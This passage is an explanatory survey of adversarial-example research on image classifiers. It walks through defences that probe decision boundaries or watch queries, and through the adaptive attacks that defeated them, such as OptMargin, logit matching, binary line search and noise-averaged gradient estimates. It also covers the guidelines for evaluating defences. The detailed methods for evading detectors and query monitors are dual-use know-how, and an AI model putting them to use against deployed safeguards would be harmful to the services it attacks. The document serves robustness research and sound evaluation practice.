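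Chen and colleagues also note that a system may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Query-monitoring defences use this idea, storing a compact record of recent inputs and raising an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely. The standard attacks are easy to recognise because each round of HopSkipJump sends a hundred or more near-copies of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. But catching HopSkipJump with its default settings is weak evidence that a monitor will catch an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can make successive queries less alike, though this makes the attack less efficient. In published adaptive evaluations, this approach defeated several monitors that had stopped the standard attacks. A monitor also does not change the decision boundary, so an adversarial example built on a substitute model may still succeed with a single query, which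 resembles nothing in the record.

If the service bans users, the labels returned can matter more than the number of queries. Suppose label A means "prohibited content", and an account loses access after a few inputs with that label. About half of HopSkipJump's probes fall on the prohibited side by design, or more than 400 in the first five rounds. Even the single binary search between (3, 1) and (0, 0) returns A for six of its nine queries. An attacker who started at (0, 0) and moved towards (3, 1) in steps of 0.01 would need 122 queries to find the boundary, but only the last would return A. The slower search is therefore less likely to get the account banned, a risk that the query counts in the tables above don't measure.

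## 2017 to 2021: defences that examine the boundary around an input

Several defences proposed between 2017 and 2021 probe the decision boundary around each incoming image. They classify altered copies of the image as well as the original, and use the results to correct the label or reject the image. These defences assume that an adversarial example sits in an unusual position relative to the boundary, so attackers responded by looking for adversarial examples in positions typical of normal images.

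### A vote in a small box

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, used three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter a handwritten 0 from MNIST so that a network classified it as each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around each altered image, letting every pixel vary by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the altered images, the network labelled the majority of these points 0, the correct digit.

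Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary, but closeness alone would not produce this result. In the linear example, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (2.03, −0.29) is just past the boundary and has the wrong label, B. Slightly more than half of a small square around that point is on the B side, so a vote would confirm the wrong label. A vote helps only if the boundary curves around the adversarial example. On the earlier ellipse, where the label is B inside and A outside, the point (1.90, 0.30) is just inside. About 55% of a square that extends 0.3 from it in each direction lies outside the ellipse, so the vote returns A. In thousands of dimensions, slight bends in many directions can combine to produce a much larger majority.

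The defence, region classification, labels an image by such a vote. It draws 1,000 random points from a hypercube around the image, classifies each with the ordinary network and returns the most common label. A larger hypercube corrects more adversarial examples but eventually reaches into other classes around ordinary images. Cao and Gong therefore enlarged it in steps of 0.01 for as long as accuracy on a set of unaltered images stayed at least as high as the ordinary network's. They settled on 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02, about five brightness steps, for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%. (Other researchers later turned a similar vote into a proof, under the name randomised smoothing.)

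The table gives the success rates of existing attacks against the vote. Most of these attacks succeeded every time, or almost every time, against the ordinary networks.

| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| FGSM in many small steps | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Papernot's L0 attack | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |
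| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 19% | 95% | 6% | 41% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 3% | 16% |

The cruder attacks did best because they overshoot the boundary and end up deeper in the wrong region. An attack that finds a very small change stops just past the boundary, where the vote can undo it. The defence looks much stronger in the results for targeted attacks, which are the figures Cao and Gong give in their introduction.

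They also considered an attacker who knows about the vote. Since a vote has no gradient, this attacker runs an existing attack on the ordinary network, then stretches the resulting change to move the image farther from the boundary. The best success rates were 64% on MNIST, with the change doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with the change 2.8 times as long. Stretching further made the attack worse because images left the target region on its far side. Raising the Carlini–Wagner attack's own confidence parameter, κ, worked better than stretching. With κ set high enough, targeted attacks succeeded every time, but they needed about 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10.

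Cao and Gong did not regard this as a failure, because the vote had met their goal of making attacks need more noise or succeed less often, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. They also pointed out that some of the more heavily altered digits no longer looked like the original digit to a person. They suggested future work on adversarial examples that withstand random noise, and asked researchers to test new attacks on the vote.

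### OptMargin

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, took up the invitation within a few months. Their attack, OptMargin, replaces the vote with a small ensemble that does have a gradient. Each of its 20 members is the same network looking at a shifted copy of the image:

fᵢ(x′) = f(x′ + vᵢ)

The first 19 shifts are random vectors of equal length, all perpendicular to each other, and the last one is zero, so that the unshifted image has to be misclassified as well. For each member, the attack uses a loss like Carlini and Wagner's. With y as the correct label and Z as the logits,

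ℓᵢ(x′) = max( Z_y(x′ + vᵢ) − largest other logit at x′ + vᵢ, −κ )

and the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′))

Warren He and colleagues set κ to zero, so each member only has to misclassify its input by a tiny margin. They also kept the same shifts throughout the search, as Carlini and Wagner had kept their random networks fixed when attacking the dropout detector.

An ensemble with three members shows the effect on the linear classifier. The shifts (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) raise the score by 1.5, 2 and 0, so the score at x′ must be −2 or lower for all three copies to reach the boundary. Starting from (3, 1), where the score is 8, the shortest such change has length 10/5 = 2 and ends at (1.8, −0.6). The ordinary attack stops at the boundary after a distance of 1.6, while the attack on the ensemble goes 0.4 farther, just enough to offset the largest increase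 in score.

Nineteen directions are very few out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, but the shifts were longer than the typical noise in the vote. He and colleagues hoped that random samples would mostly fall in the space between the shifted copies. They tested the attack on 100 images from each data set, with 100 samples per vote and hypercubes of the same size as Cao and Gong's. The sizes of the changes are root-mean-square averages over the pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and in brightness steps for CIFAR-10. These sizes come from a separate sample of successful attacks on the ordinary network.

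| Images | MNIST, size of change | MNIST, accuracy of the vote | CIFAR-10, size of change | CIFAR-10, accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 99% | – | 93% |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, defeating the vote required about 37% more distortion. The L2 size of the change grew from about 0.18 to 0.25, which is still invisible. On MNIST the change doubled and people could see it, though the original digit stayed recognisable. The Carlini–Wagner attack with a κ of 40 used more distortion than OptMargin on both data sets, 0.214 and 2.86, because it pushes the image deep into the wrong region whether or not that is necessary to defeat the vote.

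The vote still failed when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy on OptMargin examples was 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, although on CIFAR-10 the attack needed a change of 4.08 brightness steps against the adversarially trained network. OptMargin took up to eight minutes per image and needed 20 times as much computation as an ordinary attack, but the vote increased the defender's computation even more, by a factor of 100 for every image, adversarial or not.

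### Distances in a thousand directions

OptMargin examples withstand small random changes, but their surroundings can still differ from an ordinary image's. To compare the two, He and colleagues moved away from each CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random perpendicular directions until the label changed, recording the distance and the new label each time. For MNIST, they searched both ways along all 784 dimensions.

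Around an ordinary Carlini–Wagner example, the boundary was very close in most directions and the region beyond it almost always belonged to the original class, which is why the vote works on such examples. Around OptMargin examples the boundary was farther away, but still typically closer than around unaltered images. No single cut-off on the distance separated the two groups on MNIST, so He and colleagues trained a small neural network to do it. Its inputs were the sorted distances and three numbers that describe how far one, two or three neighbouring classes dominate the surroundings. These are the error rates for networks with ordinary training:

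| Data set | Detector trained on | False alarms | Missed Carlini–Wagner examples | Missed OptMargin examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

He and colleagues summarise the MNIST result as 90.4% accuracy, which is 100% minus the larger of the two error rates, 9.6%. The vote had classified 1% of the same kind of example correctly. But the detector reaches 90.4% only if the defender trains it on OptMargin examples. A detector trained on the older attack missed most OptMargin examples.

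The detector also did poorly against FGSM, the crudest attack. Trained and tested on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, it missed 33% of them and raised false alarms on 20% of unaltered images. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, both error rates were about 40%, little better than guessing. FGSM takes one large step, so its successful examples often land far from any boundary. OptMargin was an adaptive attack on the vote and was not designed to imitate the boundary distances around ordinary images. He et al. said that a more sophisticated attack might do so. Their detector was also slow, taking up to 70 seconds per image.

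### How logits change under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also added random noise to the input, but looked at logits instead of labels. They measured how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrank. On an ordinary image, the lead should shrink only slightly, because training makes networks fairly stable under noise. On an adversarial example, they expected the noise to undo part of the attacker's carefully chosen change and push the logits back towards the true class. The defence raises an alarm if the lead over any class shrinks by more than a threshold set for that pair of classes. The class that gains most is then a good guess at the correct label.

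Against PGD with the usual budget of 8/255, the test caught 99.1% of adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 network and raised false alarms on 0.2% of unaltered images. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%. With the guessed labels, the CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10 hardly changed the detection rate.

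Closeness to the boundary did not explain these results. Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the L2 distance to the nearest boundary on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 0.37 for PGD examples and 0.27 for unaltered images. The PGD examples were slightly farther away because PGD keeps changing an image after it crosses the boundary. Adding noise raised the probability of the true class, but typically not enough for the network to predict that class. When Roth and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over many random directions, the adversarial example appeared to sit in a cone-shaped region surrounded by the true class.

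Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and uses EOT, running PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. The test still caught 71.4% of the resulting examples on the same network, with 4.5% false alarms. They compared this with the dropout detector, which had caught only 2% in Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack. They also tried an attack that follows the gradient through the statistical test itself, but it worked less well than EOT.

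### Two ways to fail the test

Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious mistake in this evaluation. To find out why the attack had failed, they wrote out the statistic that the defence computes. Let y be the predicted class, i another class, z the logits and δ the random noise. The statistic, before normalisation, is the average change in the gap between the two logits:

E[ (z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y) − (z(x)ᵢ − z(x)_y) ]

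The second bracket does not depend on the noise, so it can come out of the average:

E[ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y ] + ( z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ ) = s₁ + s₂

Here s₂ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and s₁ is the negative of its average lead with noise. An attacker has to keep s₁ + s₂ small for every class i. The invented figures below show how different attacks would do if the alarm went off when this sum exceeded 3.

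| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| PGD example | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Carlini–Wagner example, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD example, averaged over noise | 30 | 20 | 10 |

PGD raises the lead as far as it can, so s₂ becomes abnormally large. A minimum-norm attack leaves the lead near zero, but the noise then easily changes the label and s₁ becomes large. The attack that Roth and colleagues had tried averaged over the noise to make the label stable, which lowers s₁, but its loss still rewarded the largest possible lead, which raises s₂.

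Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples with an ordinary lead. They took an unaltered image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

within the budget of 8/255. This is called logit matching. If a picture of a cat ends up with the same logits as an ordinary picture of a dog, the network labels it "dog" with ordinary confidence. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The version of the defence with a single source of noise caught 17% of the examples, and the version with ten sources, which needs thousands of noisy copies per image, caught 10%.

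Logit matching controls s₂ but not s₁. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%, and the test flagged genuine photographs more often than adversarial ones. Hosseini and others had independently published a very similar attack on the same defence in 2019.

The result applies to ordinarily trained networks. The attack would probably fail on an adversarially trained network, because earlier work had found it hard to match the logits of another class on one. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise test would work on such a network, and whether an attack that controls s₂ more directly would defeat the test.

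### Stable under noise and close to the boundary

A defence from the same year anticipated attackers who make their examples stable. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, started from two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their labels, yet a gradient attack can change them with a tiny step in the right direction. An image must pass a check for each property:

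1. The network's probabilities must change little when the defender adds Gaussian noise.
2. A gradient attack run by the defender must succeed within a small number of steps. The defender runs it once towards a chosen wrong class and once towards any other class.

The second check rejects images that are too hard to attack. It would have exposed an OptMargin-style example that had moved too far into the wrong region.

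Passing one check seemed to make the other harder to pass. An adversarial example just past the boundary passes the second check, but noise returns it to the original class. Moving it further past the boundary makes it stable under noise but makes the second check harder to pass. Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs as they optimised adversarial examples to pass the noise check. After about 100 steps, the examples became as stable as natural images, and at almost the same point the number of steps needed to change their labels began to rise. By step 400, the middle ranges of that number for natural and adversarial images barely overlapped.

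A flat boundary would create little conflict between keeping a label under random noise and being easy for a gradient attack to change. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has an L2 length of about 39. Nearly all of that noise runs along the boundary, and the component perpendicular to it is typically only 0.1. An adversarial example 0.3 past a flat boundary would therefore keep its label in all but about one in 700 noisy copies, while a gradient attack could undo it with a change of 0.3. Natural images combine these two properties in much the same way. An attacker has difficulty only if the wrong region is too narrow or too curved to contain such a point, or if the attack cannot find it.

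Yu and colleagues did build an adaptive attack, with a loss of four terms:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

The attack's loss has four terms. L₁ pushes the image towards the wrong label, L₂ towards a label that is stable under noise, L₃ towards a label that changes after one gradient step towards a random other class, and L₄ towards a label that changes after one step away from the current class. L₁ is lowest when the network swaps the probabilities of the correct and target classes and leaves the rest unchanged, because an overconfident example would stand out under noise. The attack approximated the gradients of L₃ and L₄ with BPDA. Its perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 in L-infinity, and the changes were often visible.

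The detector still caught 49% of the ImageNet examples from the strongest of these attacks, at a false alarm rate of 20%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, its worst detection rate was 26%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, caught almost nothing under comparable attacks. The results also seemed to confirm the conflict between the two checks, since the attacker appeared to evade one at the expense of the other. With small optimisation steps, the noise check caught 59% of PGD-style examples and the targeted step count caught 21%. With steps ten times as large, the noise check caught 7% and the step count caught 72%.

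### A search along a line

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one optimisation could satisfy four terms at once, especially with a single weight to balance them. They suspected that the first term dominated and the others hardly affected the result. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual training loss and more than 32% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. This gap also looked wrong, because the two rates normally differ by a few percentage points.

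The gap came from how the code implemented PGD. Standard PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. The code used the gradient itself, whose length for the training loss can be as large as 1 when the network is undecided and 0.00001 or less when it is confident. The attack therefore barely changed images that the network classified confidently. Yu and colleagues told them that leaving out the sign was intentional.

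The defence used the same steps. Its second check counted them to estimate distance to the boundary, but the count also depended on the network's confidence. An image that the network labelled confidently could need more steps than an uncertain one farther from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have been stronger with standard PGD.

Logit matching might have worked here too, but they tried something simpler. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′, then looked at the mixtures of x′ and the original image x:

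x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

This is the original image at α = 0 and the adversarial one at α = 1. The label changes somewhere between them, and just beyond that point there is often a range of α where the image is stable enough to pass the first check and close enough to the boundary to pass the second. At first they tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image because every trial runs the detector, which runs an attack of its own. It also missed solutions that a finer search would have found.

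Binary search solved both problems. If a mixture is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the attack moves it towards the original image. If the mixture is close to the boundary but unstable, the attack moves it away from the original image. If the mixture fails both checks, the attack starts again with a new x′.

In the linear example, suppose x′ is (1.2, −1.4), which is 3 away from the starting point (3, 1), and the detector accepts only points between 0.2 and 0.4 past the boundary. The halfway point is 1.5 from the start and has not crossed the boundary, so the search moves outwards. At three quarters of the way, the point is 2.25 from the start and 0.65 past the boundary, which is too far. At five eighths, it is 1.875 from the start and 0.275 past the boundary, so the detector accepts it. A detector has to leave such a gap between its two thresholds, or it would reject natural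 images too.

This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples on either dataset. Both results used the threat model that Yu and colleagues had chosen. The trade-off they had measured came from their attack on the four-term loss, and points that pass both checks were common enough for a search along one line to find them.

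### Attack as defence

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, also ran an attack on each incoming image and counted the steps, but drew the opposite conclusion, rejecting images that took too few steps to attack. They reasoned that training moves the boundary away from ordinary images, while most attacks stop just after crossing it.

They first checked this with CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter a label. On CIFAR-10, the average estimate was 0.385 for unaltered images, 0.0005 for Carlini–Wagner examples and 0.274 for FGSM examples. CLEVER took up to 19 minutes per image, so they used the number of attack steps as a faster measure. The detector applied FGSM in many small steps and took an average of 14 queries to change the label of an adversarial CIFAR-10 image and 65 for an unaltered one. The averages were 16 and 148 on MNIST, and 1 and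 4 on ImageNet.

The simpler version of the detector needs no adversarial examples for training. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the step counts for 1,000 unaltered images, and computes for each new image

(number of steps − μ) / σ

The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below −1.28, which gives a false alarm rate of about 10%. Another version compares the counts with those of known adversarial and unaltered images. With four different attacks combined, it averaged 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

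Yu and colleagues treated a high step count as suspicious, while Zhao and colleagues treated a low one as suspicious. Both could report good results because they considered different adversarial examples: the first group's were pushed deep into the wrong region to survive noise, and the second group's were left just past the boundary. The attacker therefore chooses how far an example is from the boundary. On the network that Roth and colleagues measured, unaltered images were on average 0.27 from the boundary, farther than examples from a minimum-norm attack and closer than examples from PGD.

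Zhao and colleagues discussed two adaptive attacks, one of which raises κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps from 1 to 43 and the L2 change from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, a κ of 6 increased the steps from 1.4 to 24 and the L2 change from 0.41 to 0.82. On MNIST, the detector by itself caught every example up to a κ of 15 and missed about 3% at 20.

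The 0% success rates that Zhao and colleagues emphasise come from combined defences. On MNIST they added a second detector that looks for large changes. On CIFAR-10 they used an adversarially trained network and an L2 limit of 1.6. With adversarial training alone, the attack's success rate fell from 72% at a κ of 0 to 21% at 10 and 0% at 15, because the high-confidence examples no longer fitted within the limit. The step counter caught the low-confidence examples that remained, and the attack never succeeded more than 3% of the time. This suggests that the two defences complement each other, at least against an attacker who only adjusts κ.

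The other adaptive attack would add the step count to the attacker's loss and aim directly for an ordinary value. Zhao and colleagues called it infeasible and did not run it. They argued that the step count has no gradient and that a search without gradients would have to run the detector's own attack at every step. The line search against the 2019 defence also ran the detector's attack in every trial, but binary search kept the number of trials small.

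## 2019 and 2020: rules for testing a defence, and thirteen defences retested

Several of the teams behind these defences had tested them against attackers who knew how they worked, but had still missed some attacks. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for avoiding such mistakes, which they planned to keep revising. They included each check because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the error.

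### The 2019 guidelines as a procedure

A defender who follows the main recommendations in order would do the following.

1. State the threat model, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. This rules out claims that no experiment could refute. Athalye and colleagues had given an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.
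2. Attack the whole defence, from the raw input to the final label. An attack on the classifier alone ignores any detector or preprocessing step, so the test covers only attackers who have never heard of the defence.
3. Check that the attack has converged. If doubling the number of steps produces more successes, the search was stopping too early. In the linear example, where the boundary is 1.6 from the starting point, ten steps of length 0.1 leave a score of 3 and the correct label, but twenty steps change the label.
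4. Plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy that rises with the budget reveals a faulty attack.
5. Extend the plot until accuracy reaches zero. As with Defense-GAN in 2018, an attack that still fails with no limit on the change has a fault. Some claims are also impossible for any classifier. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a typical margin larger than that.
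6. Try attacks that do not use the gradient, such as the Boundary Attack, a transfer attack from a similar undefended model, and 10,000 or more random changes to each image. If these succeed where the gradient attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
7. Release the code and the trained model, with a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an input. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them, and other researchers can find errors in an evaluation only if they can rerun it.

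At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite one defence against which an attack needed a million. A defender can't justify stopping an attack early by assuming that attackers have little computing power, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a network is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

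When an attack fails, the guidelines suggest taking the defence apart to find out why. If the defence is randomised, the tester first fixes the random choices. The attack should then succeed, and if it doesn't, something other than the randomness is blocking it. If the attack still fails after the tester has removed every component meant to protect the network, a component not meant as a defence is interfering with it. The guidelines also suggest trying any new attack on models known to be weak, including ones the testers have broken on purpose.

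Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors included an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. They used this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, but some later researchers cited the study to justify testing against no other attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that they regretted not making this purpose clear and asked others to stop citing the study this way.

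The guidelines also warn against using the list mechanically. An ineffective defence could pass every check, while adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass all of them.

### Scoring by the best attack on each image

Testers usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results affects the score. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, so reporting the lower of the two figures also gives 50%. But an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, and only images 9 and 10 withstand both, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

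Athalye and colleagues had recommended this kind of scoring in 2018, and the 2019 guidelines adopted it. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack:

robust accuracy = average over images of ( lowest result over all attacks )

where the result is 1 if the label stays correct and 0 if it does not. The guidelines note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. If it doesn't, each attack is missing adversarial examples that another one finds, and a further attack may well find more.

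Scoring each image by its worst result also prevents confusing comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. If X is a weak attack, doing better against it is little evidence that the first defence is more robust.

Randomised defences need more care to test, because they can mislabel an image by chance. If a classifier mislabels an image 5% of the time whatever the attacker does, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one error. The tester should therefore run each successful image through the defence again with new random choices, as Athalye's team did in 2018.

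### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

A year after the guidelines appeared, Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the defences' inventors had reported an adaptive attack and said they followed current practice, but none of the defences was as robust as claimed. In 2018 the usual fault had been a missing or very weak adaptive attack, whereas these inventors had tried one and stopped too soon.

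The thirteen defences were chosen to cover many kinds of defence and were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. The selection left out most defences based on adversarial training, because these change only how the network learns and leave nothing unusual for an attack to adapt to when the network is in use. The result therefore provides little evidence about adversarial training. The conference's reviewers raised concerns about the choice of defences, among other things, before the paper by Tramèr and colleagues was accepted.

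Five of the thirteen defences were detectors, including the noise test from *The Odds are Odd* and Yu and colleagues' detector with two checks. The table describes some of the others and what an attack on each must account for.

| Defence | How it works | What the attack has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Averages several networks trained to make different mistakes | An image that fools one network may not fool the average |
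| EMPIR | Combines networks whose weights are rounded to different precisions | Rounding has no useful gradient |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest | The rebuilt image differs each time, and the rebuilding step is hard to differentiate |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the predictions | The blend differs each time |
| Temporal dependency | Transcribes part of a speech recording separately and compares it with the full transcript | Both transcripts have to agree on the false text |
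| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Tries to undo changes to a small number of pixels | The budget limits how many values change, which gives no gradient to follow |

Attackers already had tools for all of these, such as EOT for random steps and BPDA for steps without a derivative. One reviewer criticised Tramèr and colleagues because most of their attacks combined existing techniques or used PGD with better settings. Tramèr and colleagues considered this the main point. If existing techniques were enough, the original testers had not lacked tools, and new tools would not have fixed their evaluations.

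Another reviewer complained that the paper did not state what each attacker could do. All thirteen defences had been claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, and the retests used the original norms and budgets. Some attacks used only the network's outputs, solely to get around masked gradients.

Across the retests, the attackers began with the simplest attack that might work and added to it only after finding out why it had failed, because an attack with many parts is hard to debug. They attacked the complete defence, or something very close to it. They also checked whether the loss measured what they wanted, and if it did but the search still failed, they changed the search method.

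### Consistent losses

An attack optimizes a loss rather than searching directly for a wrong label, and the two goals can conflict. A loss is consistent if a better value always means a more successful attack. At a minimum, no input that fails should have a better loss than one that succeeds.

The ordinary training loss does not meet this condition when there are more than two classes. It is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the attacker tries to raise it. Suppose a photograph of a cat has two altered versions within the budget:

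| Version | Cat | Dog | Horse | Label | Training loss | Largest other logit minus cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | cat | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The training loss is higher for the first version, so an attack that maximises this loss selects an image that the network still labels correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a difference between logits that is positive exactly when the network mislabels the image, and this difference is higher for the second version.

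An attacker can also target each wrong class in turn. If the target is "dog", the second version is better because its probability of "dog" is higher. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks, since lowering the correct class's score is different from raising a particular wrong class's score. On CIFAR-10, trying every target takes nine times as much computation as trying one.

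Detectors make an inconsistent loss more likely because the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose the attacker maximises the wrong class's lead minus the detector's alarm score, and the detector rejects any image with a positive alarm score. An image with a lead of 10 and an alarm score of 3 gets a total of 7, but the detector rejects it. An image with a lead of 1 and an alarm score of −1 fools both but gets a total of only 2. The attack will move towards the first image and stay there, and a tester might conclude that the detector works.

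The attacker can avoid this by maximising the smaller of the lead and the negative of the alarm score. The rejected image then gets −3 and the successful one gets 1. A larger lead no longer makes up for setting off the alarm. This loss is consistent but may still be hard to optimise, because its gradient comes from one goal at a time and an attack may switch back and forth between the two.

### k-Winners-Take-All

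One of the thirteen defences was difficult to attack because the attacker could not follow even a consistent loss. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) changed the activation function, the operation that a network applies to each layer's outputs before passing them on. They replaced the usual function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with k-WTA, which keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's values.

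A tiny change to the input can affect which values the layer keeps. For example, suppose a layer outputs 5.0 and 4.9, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by −1. Only the first value passes, so the result is 5.0. If the second value rises to 5.1, it replaces the first and the result jumps to −5.1. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because it describes only how the result changes while the layer keeps the same values.

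Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers even small changes in an input's direction are very likely to alter the set of surviving values, so an attacker encounters these jumps almost everywhere. Training still works because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change and the input stays fixed. The training loss also sums over many images, so a jump on one image changes the total only slightly.

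They knew that BPDA had defeated earlier defences of this kind but expected it to fail here. They knew of no smooth function that could stand in for k-WTA, and any stand-in would have to replace it in every layer, so the errors would accumulate. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.031 with PGD, PGD with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool and a transfer attack. In every training setup, k-WTA networks kept higher accuracy than ReLU networks under the most effective of these attacks.

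The results passed one of the standard checks for gradient masking, since transfer attacks did worse than gradient attacks, but the spread between attacks was another warning sign. On an adversarially trained ReLU network, accuracy was 46.3% under PGD, 46.8% under DeepFool and 43.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the k-WTA network with the same training, the figures were 51.4%, 70.4% and 64.4%. The spread grew from about three points to nineteen, which suggests that some of the attacks were failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Xiao and colleagues also took the accuracy they reported for each network from a single attack. Counting an image as correct only if it withstood every attack might have lowered that accuracy.

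Tramèr and colleagues treated the network as a whole instead of looking for a smooth stand-in for each layer. They estimated the direction in which the loss rose on average in a small neighbourhood around the image. They added random noise to the image, measured the loss of each noisy copy, and averaged the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that raised the loss. Each estimate used 20,000 noisy copies. PGD then followed the estimate in place of the network's own gradient.

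A jagged version of the linear example shows why this works. Along the shortest path from (3, 1) to the boundary, the ordinary score after a distance r is 8 − 5r. Suppose a defence makes the score rise at a rate of 5 over each stretch of 0.01 and then drop suddenly by 0.1. The score still falls by 0.05 per stretch, so the boundary is still about 1.6 away. But the gradient points the wrong way everywhere, and averaging the gradients of many nearby points would not correct this. Comparing scores gives the correct slope of −5, because the score is 7.5 at a point 0.1 ahead and 8.5 at a point 0.1 behind.

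The noise must be large enough to span many jumps but small enough to show how the loss changes near the image. In 3,072 dimensions, most random vectors give little information about the best direction, which is why the attack uses so many copies.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0% | – |
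| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claim for the adversarially trained k-WTA network as 50.0%.)

The last row shows that k-WTA removed nearly all of the protection that adversarial training gives a ReLU network. This is probably because adversarial training is only as good as the attack that supplies its examples. PGD could not find strong examples on a k-WTA network, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in a similar way in 2018, though less severely.

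### A standard with no stopping point

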